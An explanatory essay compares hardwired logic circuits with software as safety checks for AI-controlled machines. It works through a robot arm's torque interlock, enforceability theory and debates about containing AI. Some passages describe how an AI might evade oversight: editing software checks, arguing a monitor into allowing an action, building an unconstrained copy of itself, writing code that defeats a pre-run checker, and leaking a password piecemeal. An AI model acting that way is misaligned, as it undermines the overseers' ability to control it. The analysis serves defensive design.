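# Hardware and software safety checks for AI systems: fixed logic circuits compared with programs

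## Safety checks built from logic gates and safety checks written as programs

A safety check is a mechanism that allows or blocks an action based on the signals it receives. Examples include the door interlock on a lift and the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor when it gets too hot. Engineers now want such checks for machines and computer systems controlled by artificial intelligence, and they can build the decision logic in two ways. They can wire logic gates, small electronic switches that combine on-off signals, into a fixed circuit whose function no program can change after it leaves the factory. Or they can write a program for a general-purpose computer.

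The choice between logic gates and a program matters more for an AI than for a lift, because the AI is itself software and may be able to find and edit other software, including the check. If the check is a second AI model, the first may even be able to persuade it to change its decision.

Most of what follows uses the example of a robot arm that packs cartons in a warehouse where people work within its reach. An AI model interprets camera images and sends commands to the arm's motors. A safety check has to stop the arm when a command would hurt someone.

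### From the sensor to the halted machine

A safety check, whether a circuit or a program, is one link in a chain. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian engineering course text, divides the chain in industrial plants into input elements that measure something, a logic solver that decides, and final elements that act on the plant. In one example, a transmitter measures the pressure in a tank and the logic solver compares the reading with a limit. If the pressure exceeds the limit, the solver switches a small electrically operated valve, which closes the large shutdown valve. In the arm, a torque sensor in the elbow joint might measure twisting force, and a circuit or program would compare it with a limit. If the torque exceeded the limit, a contactor (a heavy-duty relay) would cut the motor's power while a brake brought the arm to rest.

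Engineers say that the check trips when it triggers a stop. If nothing dangerous was happening at the time, they call it a spurious trip. A trip is meant to bring the machine to a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. For the arm, that is usually standstill with the brake on. Safe states vary widely between machines. Lundteigen gives an aircraft's safe state as continued flight to the nearest defined airport.

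A fail-safe device goes to its safe state by itself when it loses power or a sensor signal. For example, a contactor that needs current to stay closed will open in a power cut and stop the arm on a packing line. This design causes more spurious trips, because every flicker in the supply also halts the line.

Lundteigen counts two safety systems as independent only if each has its own input elements, logic solver and final elements. If the arm's AI and its safety check rely on the same camera, grease on the lens blinds both, however well the check is built. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards.

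The signal, the decision and the cut-off device are harder to identify for an AI that runs in a data centre and acts over the internet. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI uses an AI monitor to read its agents' written reasoning and alert staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The signal is therefore text, and a model and a person share the decision. A powerful system runs across many machines, so there is no single power supply to disconnect. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that instead blocks the credentials an agent needs to do its work.

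### From a fuse to trained behaviour

Designs for the deciding part form a range, which runs roughly from the hardest to alter to the easiest.

The simplest check is a fuse, a wire in the arm's motor supply that melts when the current gets too high. The wire serves as the sensor, the decision logic and the cut-off. A relay, a switch operated by an electromagnet, allows slightly more complex checks. For example, an electrician can route the electromagnet's current through a contact on the guard gate, so the arm loses power whenever somebody opens the gate.

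Gates make it easy to combine conditions. Combinational logic is a circuit of gates without memory or loops, so its output depends only on its present inputs. For the arm, the whole rule might be:

allow = (gate closed) AND (emergency stop not pressed) AND (commanded torque ≤ 80 newton-metres)

The same inputs give the same answer tomorrow, whatever has happened in between.

Some safety checks must depend on past inputs as well as current ones. For example, an arm that has tripped should stay still until a person presses reset, even if the torque command returns to normal. The circuit above cannot enforce this because it keeps no record of the trip. Sequential logic adds memory elements, commonly flip-flops that store one bit each, and one flip-flop is enough for the arm's reset rule. A sequential circuit with permanent wiring is still a fixed circuit, although people sometimes use "hardwired"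 to mean only gates without memory.

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose gates engineers connect by loading a configuration file. On the arm, it could hold the same torque rule and the same reset. If the chip were rewritable, an engineer could lower the limit from 80 to 60 newton-metres by loading a new file. *Application of Field Programmable Gate Arrays in Instrumentation and Control Systems*, a 2016 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, distinguishes FPGAs that keep their configuration in rewritable memory from "antifuse" types, in which a strong current forms permanent connections. The plant has to replace an antifuse chip to change its logic. The guide also records that the US nuclear regulator already required developers to treat FPGA design as a form of software development. That seems fair, since designers describe the circuit in a text language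 and can make logic and syntax errors, much as programmers do.

Firmware is software stored in a device and run by a small processor inside it. Many manufacturers now send out firmware updates, although the regulator, the NRC, cites an engineering dictionary that calls firmware "read-only software". In the arm's elbow, firmware might read the torque sensor a thousand times a second and open the contactor when a reading exceeds the limit. Unlike the gates, it carries out instructions one after another and can get stuck, so designers often add a watchdog timer, a separate timer that forces a reset or a stop if the program fails to signal it on time.

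A separate computer can run far more complex checks. Ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete, meaning they can express any computation, given unlimited memory and time. A program on this computer could track everyone in the warehouse on camera, predict where they and the arm will be in two seconds, and stop the arm if its path meets anyone's. Programmers often write firmware in the same languages, so the programs on the elbow's processor differ from those on the separate computer mainly in their size and in how much programmers restrict them, rather than in principle.

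The same program can run on the computer that runs the AI model. This is cheap and convenient, and most safeguards for today's AI systems are software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls monitoring and intervention methods nearly ubiquitous among frontier systems, but describes the monitors as imperfect and vulnerable to adversarial attack. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a Princeton University study, Ma and Forzani (2026) worry that the broad permissions an agent needs on the host machine to be useful may also let it reach a check that runs in the same software.

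At the far end of the range, a robot arm has no separate safety check. Developers train the model to prefer gentle movements, and the same network that chooses the arm's next movement also has to avoid dangerous ones. If the network's estimate of the distance to a person's hand is wrong, no independent part of the model can catch the error.

Terms such as "hardware-anchored" and "hardware-level" can cover at least four of these designs, from the combinational circuit to firmware on a security processor, and people sometimes use them more broadly still. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a forum post from August 2026, proposes that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, refuse to load models without a safety certificate. Under the proposal, the check would ideally be in Nvidia's driver, which is software.

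Real hardware proposals tend to include memory too. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes an off-switch that needs a usage counter, random numbers and cryptography. An earlier version was firmware. Ma and Forzani's throttles, which slow a chip down, contain about 10,000 flip-flops in total.

The proposal that sounds most like pure gates is a product plan from the company BRIK64 for a chip that does not yet exist. BRIK64's *Hardware that says no* describes a chip that would sit between the AI's processor and the rest of the computer, receive a description of each proposed action, and return either ALLOW or BLOCK. Each basic operation would be a combinational circuit with no firmware. Yet the operations include memory access, and users could swap in new policies while the chip is running. According to *Stop Teaching Robots to Want Safety. Make Unsafe Actions Impossible*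 (2026), also from BRIK64, a policy would load as a configuration file that wires the operations together, "like an FPGA", so the rule could change without changing the circuits for the basic operations. The company's *BPU* (2026) schedules an FPGA prototype for 2026 and a first purpose-made chip for 2028. For now, customers can use a version of the policies that compiles to ordinary software.

Few proposals use only combinational logic, which has no memory. An argument that holds for such logic may fail for a chip that contains a counter or accepts new configuration files.

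### The case for fixed circuits

Before their work on throttles, the Princeton researchers described the idea in an early post as a "hardware lifeline". They argued that bad actors can hack software safeguards and bypass them just when people need them, so they wanted a non-programmable safeguard inside the hardware that the AI runs on, an emergency stop that only humans could press. They assumed that chip manufacturing stays secure and that the AI, as software, cannot alter the hardware it runs on.

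The lifeline is mostly a proposal about the cut-off device. If a person presses the button, that person still makes the decision, presumably after a sensor or program has raised an alarm. Ma and Forzani keep this division by treating the detection of bad behaviour as a separate research problem and working on enforcement. BRIK64 would put the decision itself into the chip, which is more ambitious and needs more justification.

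Interest in hardware safety checks extends beyond universities and start-ups. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told an industry conference in 2025 that much safety work sits in software and assumes that the hardware is secure and that somebody can pull the plug. He concluded that safety "has to be built into the hardware," according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, also argues for physically enforced limits that do not depend on the state of any software.

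At its strongest, the case for fixed circuits comes to four claims.

A fixed circuit responds in billionths of a second because signals pass through only a short row of gates, with no delays from an operating system. Gates also work in parallel, so the circuit can check several conditions at the same time. The IAEA guide mentions safety functions in boiling water reactors that must respond within 20 milliseconds, a limit that FPGAs can meet but most microprocessor-based controllers cannot easily meet. Critics reply that the decision is rarely the slow part of a stop, and that stopping immediately can be dangerous.

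A check built as a combinational circuit always finishes, because the circuit has no loop to get stuck in and its output settles once the signals have crossed the longest path through the gates. Similarly, the IAEA says that FPGAs avoid infinite loops and scheduling problems if designers keep the configuration simple and put no processor inside it. However, a careful programmer can also write a check with a fixed limit on its running time and add a watchdog timer that triggers a stop if the answer is late.

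People can test a small logic circuit on every possible input. BRIK64's example policy for a robot arm takes an eight-bit number for commanded torque, another for commanded force and one bit for the emergency stop. That makes 17 bits, or 131,072 possible inputs. A test bench that tries a million inputs a second would cover them all in about an eighth of a second. No one can do that for the program that follows people around the warehouse. The number of cases doubles with each added bit, so complete testing suits only rules with very few input bits. It also cannot show that 80 newton-metres was the wrong limit. Such an error is a systematic fault, a mistake in specification or design that is present in every copy of the device.

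Lastly, an AI cannot overwrite a permanent circuit or change its logic by sending it a message. A program, by contrast, is stored in memory as data, which anything with the right permissions can overwrite. This is probably what draws most people to hardware checks, and Ma and Forzani assume in their threat model that neither the AI nor a human attacker can alter the circuits on the chip. However, an AI that controls the signals reaching the gates can defeat the check without altering the gates themselves. And because the circuit is permanent, engineers cannot correct mistakes in it.

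## What a fixed circuit can and cannot check

The torque rule for the packing arm is short enough to write out gate by gate. Suppose the AI sends each torque command as an eight-bit number t, which runs from 0 to 255, and each step stands for two-thirds of a newton-metre. The limit of 80 newton-metres is then t = 120. Call the bits t7 (worth 128) down to t0 (worth 1). Two more inputs come from switches: e is 1 while somebody presses the emergency stop, and g is 1 while the guard is closed. With ∧ for AND, ∨ for OR and ¬ for NOT, the whole check is

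allow = ¬t7 ∧ ¬(t6 ∧ t5 ∧ t4 ∧ t3 ∧ (t2 ∨ t1 ∨ t0)) ∧ ¬e ∧ g

The term ¬t7 blocks every number from 128 up. Since 120 is 64 + 32 + 16 + 8, its bits t6 to t3 are all 1 and its last three bits are 0. A number under 128 exceeds 120 exactly when t6 to t3 are all 1 and at least one of the last three bits is also 1, and the long bracket detects this case. So 120 (01111000 in binary) passes and 121 (01111001) does not.

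Ten input bits make 1,024 combinations, few enough to test them all. The circuit allows 121 of them, one for each torque value from 0 to 120 with the guard closed and the emergency stop released. An engineer could build the circuit from nine two-input gates and three inverters.

Even this circuit relies on the motor controller encoding torque in the expected way, which the gates cannot check. If a technician fits a controller that counts in whole newton-metres, the same twelve gates will allow 120 newton-metres. If the new controller uses t7 as a minus sign, the gates will block every command to turn the elbow backwards, however gentle.

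### Rules that need memory or another sensor

Suppose the elbow's gearbox overheats when the average torque stays above 90 for ten seconds, and the AI now commands t = 110. The command is harmless if the arm has been idling, but the check should stop it if the arm has held 110 for the past ten seconds. The ten input bits are the same in both cases, so a circuit without memory has to give the same answer. The designer could lower the limit to 90 to guarantee that the average never exceeds it, but the arm could then never lift a heavy carton, even for a second.

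A circuit with memory can easily check a rule about average torque over ten seconds. At a thousand readings a second, storing ten seconds of torque values takes 80,000 bits. If the ten-second window moves forward only once a second, the circuit can store one-second totals instead, which takes about 200 bits. Combinational logic cannot check the rule because it has no memory, but a fixed circuit can include enough memory for either method.

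Memory does not help the circuit detect a hazard that its inputs don't measure. The arm swings at t = 60, half the limit, towards a packer who is leaning over the conveyor. The torque is low, the guard is closed and nobody has pressed the button. The circuit allows the command, because none of its inputs depends on where the packer is.

*AI Harness* (2026), a paper on certifying the control layer around AI agents, gives a general form of this limit. Suppose a machine can be in several conditions, and no response is safe in more than one of them. A check that chooses its response from present inputs alone then needs at least one distinct input value for each condition. The arm should back away if it has pinned someone's hand against the table, but not if someone is standing behind it. No rule that reads only t, e and g can get both cases right. A program that read only the same ten bits and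 kept no record of the past would also fail in these cases.

Timing also limits what the check can do. If a packer steps forward after the check has approved a movement, and nothing in the inputs gave warning, better information about the earlier moment would not have helped. *AI Harness* states that the approved action must then be safe under every disturbance the designer assumes possible. This is a reason to keep the arm's movements slow and weak enough that a surprise does little damage.

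A light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, could detect the packer but could not tell a person from a carton. It would supply a bit p that turns 1 when something breaks a beam, and the designer would add ∧ ¬p to the formula. The logic would stay simple, but the cartons the arm is meant to move would also set p to 1. Telling a carton from a forearm probably takes a camera and image-recognition software or hardware, most likely a neural network. If that network runs as a program, the fixed circuit is enforcing a program's classification.

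### Rules that a check can enforce by halting

Better sensors and more memory extend what a check can do, but they don't remove every limit. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a mechanism can enforce if it follows a system step by step and halts it when it is about to break one. The paper is about computer security, and the mechanisms it covers include hardware as well as software.

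A monitor that observes a system as it runs and halts the system when it breaks a rule can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some specified bad thing never happens. The monitor can observe only the current run, so whether the rule is broken must depend on that run alone. It cannot observe future steps, so later steps must not be able to undo a violation. It has to halt the system at some point, so every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps. Formally, if a run breaks the rule, there is a step i such that every run with the same first i steps also breaks it.

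The torque limit and the ten-second average meet all these conditions. "Pack every carton eventually" does not, because the arm might still pack the carton no matter how long it has taken, so a violation is never certain. Halting the arm would not get the carton packed either. Secrecy also fails, because whether the arm's movements reveal what is in the cartons depends on how it would have moved with different contents, which a single run cannot show.

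One of Schneider's examples suits AI agents fairly well: a program that has read a file may not send messages afterwards. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", so one flip-flop and a few gates would be enough. Supplying the right input signals is harder, because someone has to find every operation that amounts to sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may lie deep inside the system. An agent with internet access can leak a secret through a web search as well as through an email. If the designer doesn't count search queries as sending, the circuit will allow that leak even when it works exactly as designed.

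Some rules need more memory than any machine has. A rule that compares a value with the sum of all its earlier values must store a total that can grow without limit, so neither a chip nor a real computer can enforce it. Schneider did not expect this to matter much, because the policies that real systems enforce need only modest storage.

A halting monitor also cannot enforce every safety property. For example, a rule might require the gripper to release a trapped hand within two seconds. A violation shows at a definite moment, but halting the arm doesn't open the gripper, and the two seconds still run out. Schneider's own example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a shared resource. A mechanism that can issue commands, such as "open the gripper", can enforce some rules that a mechanism that can only halt the system cannot.

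Designers can sometimes work around these limits by enforcing a stricter rule than the one they want. Nobody can build a halting monitor for "the arm's movements reveal nothing about the contents", but a monitor for "the arm follows the same path at the same speed every time" is possible and has nearly the same effect. However, the stricter rule also stops many harmless movements. A rule that forbids all movement implies every other rule of this kind, but it would make the arm useless.

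Schneider's result favours neither circuits nor programs, as long as both only follow a system's steps and halt it. The result does not cover compilers and theorem provers, because they examine a program's text before it runs and so give information about runs that have not happened. Hardware helps meet Schneider's assumption that the system cannot tamper with the monitor. But permanent wiring does not guarantee that the monitor's inputs correctly and completely reflect what the system is doing, which Schneider also assumes.

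### Young's argument for physical limits

Young turns to hardware for a different reason, arguing that specifying good behaviour in software faces limits that better engineering will not remove. The 2025 paper is a three-page summary of ongoing work that combines a result about computation, a result about information and a proposal for physical limits.

Young's computational result concerns an AI that checks whether it has understood its instructions. In the simplified version, the instructions contain ambiguous terms with two possible meanings each, and constraints on which meanings fit together. The AI must determine whether any consistent reading exists. Young converts 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into this one by turning each true-or-false variable into an ambiguous term and each logical clause into a constraint. The problem is therefore NP-complete, which means that a computer can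 check a proposed reading quickly, but nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to find one quickly in every case. Thirty ambiguous terms allow about a billion readings. Young concludes that any practical system that makes such judgements fast must use rules of thumb, which leave some edge cases unverified.

That conclusion is a bit strong, because NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and software often solves large practical instances of such problems. More importantly for the choice between circuits and programs, the difficulty comes from the problem, not the hardware or software used to solve it. A chip that had to verify its own interpretation of "harm" would face the same difficulty. Young's result doesn't apply to the torque circuit because its designers gave it an easier problem, comparing t with 120, which a program could also do without that difficulty.

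The information result is about whether a specification can ever be complete. Young writes O for the truth about whether something is harmful and I for the AI's specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the truth is beforehand. The mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. (The letter I does double duty here.) Young's claim is that

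I(O;I) < H(O)

whenever H(O) > 0, which Young takes to hold for any concept that is ambiguous or depends on context, whatever the learning algorithm and however much data it has.

As stated, this doesn't follow. By definition, I(O;I) = H(O) − H(O|I), where H(O|I) is the uncertainty about O that remains once the specification's result is known. The inequality is strict only if H(O|I) > 0, so H(O) > 0 is not enough. For example, suppose "harmful" meant only that t > 120, and half of all commands exceeded 120. H(O) would be one bit, and the mutual information would also be one bit because the torque comparison would always classify commands correctly.

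Young appeals to the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. The theorem establishes only "no more than". To get "less than", one must also assume that the available evidence never fully settles what is harmful. This seems right for harm in the ordinary sense, and Young can point to medicine, where people have tried for millennia to specify harm and have not finished. But the strict inequality then rests mainly on this assumption, and the theorem adds little.

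Young also proposes the ratio I(O;I)/H(O) as a measure of how well aligned a system is. The arm example shows that this measure needs some correction. A circuit that blocks every command has a constant output, which carries no information about harm, so its ratio is 0, although the arm never moves and never hits anyone. A circuit whose output was accidentally inverted, so that it allowed exactly the harmful commands, would have a ratio of 1. If harmful and harmless commands are equally common, a check that classifies nine in ten of each correctly has a ratio of about 0.53, and so does a check that classifies nine in ten of each incorrectly.

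An incomplete specification may still be safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. The torque rule omits almost everything people care about, but that would hardly matter for an arm bolted down in a locked, empty room.

A more useful result would establish how much information a safe specification needs. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) does this for reward functions, the scores that some AI systems learn to maximise. Under certain statistical assumptions, it proves a minimum for the information that a safe reward function must share with the true one, and argues that this amount can be prohibitive. The minimum depends partly on attainability, the highest probability with which a well-informed agent could bring about a given outcome. The theorem isn't about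 hardware, but it suggests that physical limits might help, because an agent that can do less may need less exact instructions. Young leaves for future work much the same question of whether a cap on force reduces what the software has to get right.

Young proposes physical bounds on a robot's speed, force and reach. Young compares them to a circuit breaker, which responds to current regardless of anyone's intentions, and says that they cannot be "convinced" or "tricked". The idea has merit because a cap on force limits one kind of damage without anyone having to define harm, and it works the same way whether the AI is malicious, confused or badly trained.

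Still, a hardwired limit is also a specification, because somebody has to choose the quantity and the number based on a guess about what hurts people. At the 80 newton-metre limit, ignoring the arm's own weight, the arm presses with 80 newtons on a person pinned a metre from the elbow joint and with 320 newtons on a person pinned 25 centimetres from it. The circuit allows both. It also allows a gentle movement with a box cutter in the gripper. Some of the commands that pass would hurt people and some would not, and the circuit's output doesn't distinguish them. So H(O|I) > 0 for the circuit as well, and Young's inequality holds for the hardware as much as for the software it is supposed to back up.

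If *The Specification Trap* (2025) is right, permanence may be a drawback. The paper attributes the weakness of specifications to closure, which means settling the values once and not revising them, though it does not call specifications useless. A specification etched into a chip is about as closed as a specification can be. The arm's torque limit, however, does not have to track changes in human values, because it only has to be low enough to be safe, and the same number can meet that requirement for a long time.

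Young calls the hardware a complement to software alignment and intends it for embodied AI, which is the right scope. An agent that writes emails produces no torque for a circuit to limit. A circuit with a counter could cap how many messages the agent sends in an hour, which may be worth having, but one message can be enough to leak a password.

### The fuse and the software ammeter

A similar problem came up in 2012 in the comments under *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, an essay by the early AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether a very capable AI would be safe if it only gave advice. A commenter called Strange7 suggested hardwiring such an AI to be extremely naive about how easily it could manipulate its users. Another commenter, Shmi, tried to define "hardwiring" with examples such as the reflex that jerks a hand away from something hot. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who can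 say how to do this in hardware can also say how to do it in software, although the hardware version might be more secure against design flaws.

Shmi replied with the example of a fuse, which blows when a device draws too much power, whatever the software is doing. A program could do the same job by reading a digital ammeter and shutting the system down above a certain current. Engineers often install such programs, Shmi wrote, but almost never as the only safeguard, because software is less reliable and easier to subvert. A program can bypass the fuse only by getting someone outside to attach a thick wire in parallel.

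Yudkowsky accepted the example but drew a different lesson from it. The software ammeter works because its designer can describe what it has to do: read the current, compare it with a limit, and shut down if the current exceeds it. Promising to hardwire a check does little to help someone who cannot describe what the check should do. Yudkowsky granted that the hardwired version is "moderately harder to subvert", presuming the design errors are small. But an AI that can affect the outside world might build a copy of itself without the hardware constraint, or build something else that modifies the original hardware.

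I think the two were closer than the thread makes them sound.

Excess current is easy to define, so a fuse has the advantage that Shmi claimed for it. No equivalent device exists for "do not manipulate the user", which is hard to define. The arm has rules of both kinds. An engineer can quickly wire up "no more than 80 newton-metres", but "do not hurt anyone" must first be translated into signals and limits, which is most of the difficulty.

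Others in the thread defended hardwiring more modestly. Johnicholas compared it to a lid over a dangerous button. If a hand slips once in a hundred movements, and the slips are independent, the two slips needed to lift the lid and press the button happen together once in ten thousand. Yudkowsky called it "wise and sane" to add such layers to a system that its designers already believe to be fundamentally safe, but objected to relying on them as the main guarantee. RichardWein pointed out that an AI that cannot modify code in read-only memory might still avoid running it. A circuit can be bypassed too, so the torque circuit protects people only if every command to the motor has to pass through it.

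### Neural networks made of gates

Yudkowsky's objection assumes that someone must state a rule before anyone can build it into a circuit, but training can produce a circuit whose rule nobody wrote down.

*LILogic Net* (Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis, 2025) trains networks made entirely of two-input logic gates. There are 16 possible functions of two bits, including AND and OR. During training, each gate is a weighted blend of all 16, and its inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so AND, for instance, becomes multiplication. This makes the network smooth enough for the usual training methods, which adjust the weights in small steps to reduce the error. The same process determines which earlier gates feed each later one. At the end, each gate keeps only its most heavily weighted function and connections, which leaves a purely combinational circuit.

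A circuit of 8,000 gates correctly identified 98.45% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set, making about 155 mistakes in 10,000 images. A circuit of 256,000 gates reached 60.98% on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Fojcik and colleagues note that an earlier design reached 86.29% with far more gates. Such circuits can also be implemented directly in silicon. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) describes one laid out in the standard cells of a 130-nanometre chip process, with a training rule that accounts for the area each gate occupies.

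A network like this could in principle supply the arm's missing bit p by taking a camera image and outputting 1 when a person is in the way. The whole check would then be a fixed circuit, with no program. But it would have little in common with the twelve gates at the start, because no engineer chose its connections and there may be no gate that anyone could identify as the one for "hand". Each MNIST image enters the circuit as 784 bits, which allow about 10^236 inputs, too many to test. Researchers can prove some properties of such networks with automatic logic solvers, but only properties that someone has managed to state. If the circuit made mistakes at the MNIST rate, it would misjudge about 15 pictures in every thousand.

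Engineers are now putting whole language models into hardware as well. The start-up Taalas has built the HC1, a chip with Llama 3.1 8B hardwired into it. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes it as a technology demonstrator and gives the maker's figure of almost 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes "One Model, One Chip", with the model's weights as physical constants, and likens the result to an old game cartridge. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) estimates that hardwiring a model of 120 billion parameters by the straightforward method would need at least $6 billion worth of photomasks, the stencils for printing chips. It estimates that putting the weights into the metal wiring instead would cut the mask cost 112-fold.

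These chips are only partly fixed. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) explains that a language model with hardwired weights must still store intermediate results for the text it has already processed. Such a chip is therefore sequential, not combinational. According to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator...* (2026), the HC1 also has an adjustable context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) and accepts low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Anyone who can load an adapter can therefore change what the chip does without changing its wiring.

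If a company used such a chip, with the adapters disabled, as a safety check for an AI agent, the agent would describe each proposed action in text and the hardwired model would reply "allow" or "block". The agent could not alter the model's weights, but it could still describe the action misleadingly or argue that this case was an exception. Wording that gets a wrong "allow" from the software version of the model would presumably get one from the chip too. The torque circuit cannot be persuaded because it reads only a torque value and two switch positions, which cannot convey an argument. A program that read only those ten bits would be just as hard to persuade.

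## Whether the check always finishes and can be proved correct

Even a check that no argument can change is useless if it never finishes or gives the wrong result. Supporters of fixed circuits say that a circuit always gives a result and that people can prove in advance that the result will be correct. Some circuits do always give a result, but so do many programs. Whether people can prove the result correct depends mostly on the size of the check.

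### Why a circuit without loops settles

Suppose each gate in the twelve-gate torque circuit takes at most one nanosecond to respond to a change at its inputs. Gates connected only to the input bits have their final outputs after one nanosecond, gates that also depend on those gates have theirs after two, and so on. The circuit has no feedback, so no gate depends on its own output. If the designer arranges the gates well, the longest path passes through five of them, so the circuit settles within five nanoseconds for each of its 1,024 possible inputs.

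Before the circuit settles, its output can be wrong. Suppose the torque command drops from 128 to 127. Both are over the limit of 120, so the circuit should block throughout. But the change in t7 passes through only two gates before the last one, while the changes in the other seven bits pass through up to four. The change in t7 would make the command acceptable on its own, so if every gate takes one nanosecond, the circuit outputs "allow" between the third and the fifth nanosecond. A contactor is far too slow to react to that, but a digital motor controller might read the output during that time. Designers therefore add a flip-flop that samples the output only after the longest path has had time to settle.

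A fixed circuit with memory may never produce a result. Its gates settle within each clock cycle, but the cycles can continue forever. For example, a circuit that waits for the torque sensor to signal "reading ready" will wait indefinitely if somebody cuts the cable. An ordinary processor is also a fixed circuit with memory, and it can run programs that never end. The guarantee that a check finishes therefore comes from the absence of loops, not from the use of hardware.

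### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, G. G takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text. If H outputs "it stops", G runs forever. If H outputs "it runs forever", G stops. When G is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs about it, so H cannot be correct for every program and input.

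Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost every question about what programs do. One such question is whether a program for the arm ever commands a torque above 120. Given any program M and input x, a programmer can write a new program that first runs M on x without moving the arm, and then commands 121. The new program breaks the limit exactly when M stops on x. Anyone who could correctly decide whether any given program breaks the limit could therefore solve the halting problem. The general proof works the same way, with some other behaviour in place of the command. Rice's theorem applies to any property that concerns a program's behaviour rather than its text, and that some programs have and others lack.

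Programs that are difficult to check can look ordinary. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps and it did nothing forbidden, but it could still do so at a number it had not reached. Running a program for long enough exposes any forbidden action it will take, but cannot prove that every safe program is safe.

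The theorems rule out a single procedure that works on every program, always finishes and always gives the right answer. They still allow a procedure that rejects all unsafe programs and some safe ones, or one that handles only programs written in a restricted form. They also allow proofs that particular programs are safe.

### The dispute over containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the halting problem to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. Their proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary second program and then harms people, so deciding whether the first program causes harm requires deciding whether the second one halts. They assume that a superintelligence could simulate every possible program and would take the state of the world as its input. They therefore conclude that no algorithm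 can contain it.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers likewise want to check a particular program, not every possible one. They could also design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. They accept that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. But they think a machine meant to deal with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way.

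CSER's logical argument is stronger, and there is an even simpler reply based on the torque circuit. If an AI of any complexity runs any program behind the circuit, whether it will ever request a torque of 121 may well be undecidable. But the circuit doesn't have to predict the AI, because it intercepts the output. 1,024 tests are enough to establish that no such request will reach the motor through the circuit.

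This reply works only for harms that somebody can describe as a signal, and Alfonseca and colleagues were concerned with harm in general. CSER also concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, builds a separate formal theory of the traits people might want in such machines and finds that Rice's theorem does not, in general, settle whether a machine is contained or moral. On this account the question remains open for many traits, but this does not show that any of them is easy to check.

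The hard cases, in which a program runs for a long time before performing a forbidden action, are rare among random programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% performed the forbidden action. A test that ran each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions. A test that ran for 128 steps missed none at any program length.

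To defeat the checker, Pérez-Acle had a program run it on the program's own code, under a fixed time limit, and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. Every checker that used less than roughly the whole time limit gave the wrong answer. This is a concern when inspecting an AI's code before running it, because the AI might write the code to defeat the inspection. The same method doesn't work against a check that monitors the program as it runs and blocks the forbidden action.

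### Machines that must halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, start from the same theorems but conclude, more hopefully, that developers should build AI systems that are certain to halt. They assume there is already a judge, a program that reads an AI's input and output and returns "acceptable" or "unacceptable". By Rice's theorem, no verifier can tell for every possible AI whether the judge would accept all of that AI's outputs.

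An ordinary neural network, unlike an arbitrary program, always finishes a pass, because each pass is a fixed series of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions. If the input has L bits, a tester could in principle try all 2^L inputs and run the judge on each result. The question is therefore decidable, but testing every input is rarely practical, since even the small digit images in the last section had 784 bits.

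The more useful proposal in the paper is an output filter. The judge examines each output from the model, and if the judge rejects it, the system substitutes a fallback that the judge is known to accept. The combined system then satisfies the judge on every input, and nobody has to understand the model. The torque circuit is a filter of this kind, with "stay still" as its fallback. For this to work, the model and the judge both have to finish, and an acceptable fallback has to exist for every input. Melo and colleagues assume that such a fallback exists, but "stay still" may not be acceptable when the arm has pinned somebody's hand. They name writing the judge as the main practical difficulty.

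A loop can remove the guarantee that a check finishes. A language model produces text one token at a time until it generates an end marker, which may never come, so operators cut the model off after a fixed number of tokens. An agent adds an outer loop, in which the model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until it marks the task complete. This loop may never end, even though each pass through it does. It also takes very little work to add. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), a talk by the maintainer of a popular software-testing library, calls a "trivial for-loop" the only difference between a tool and an agent. A judge that reads one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many outputs, such as an agent leaking a password one letter per message.

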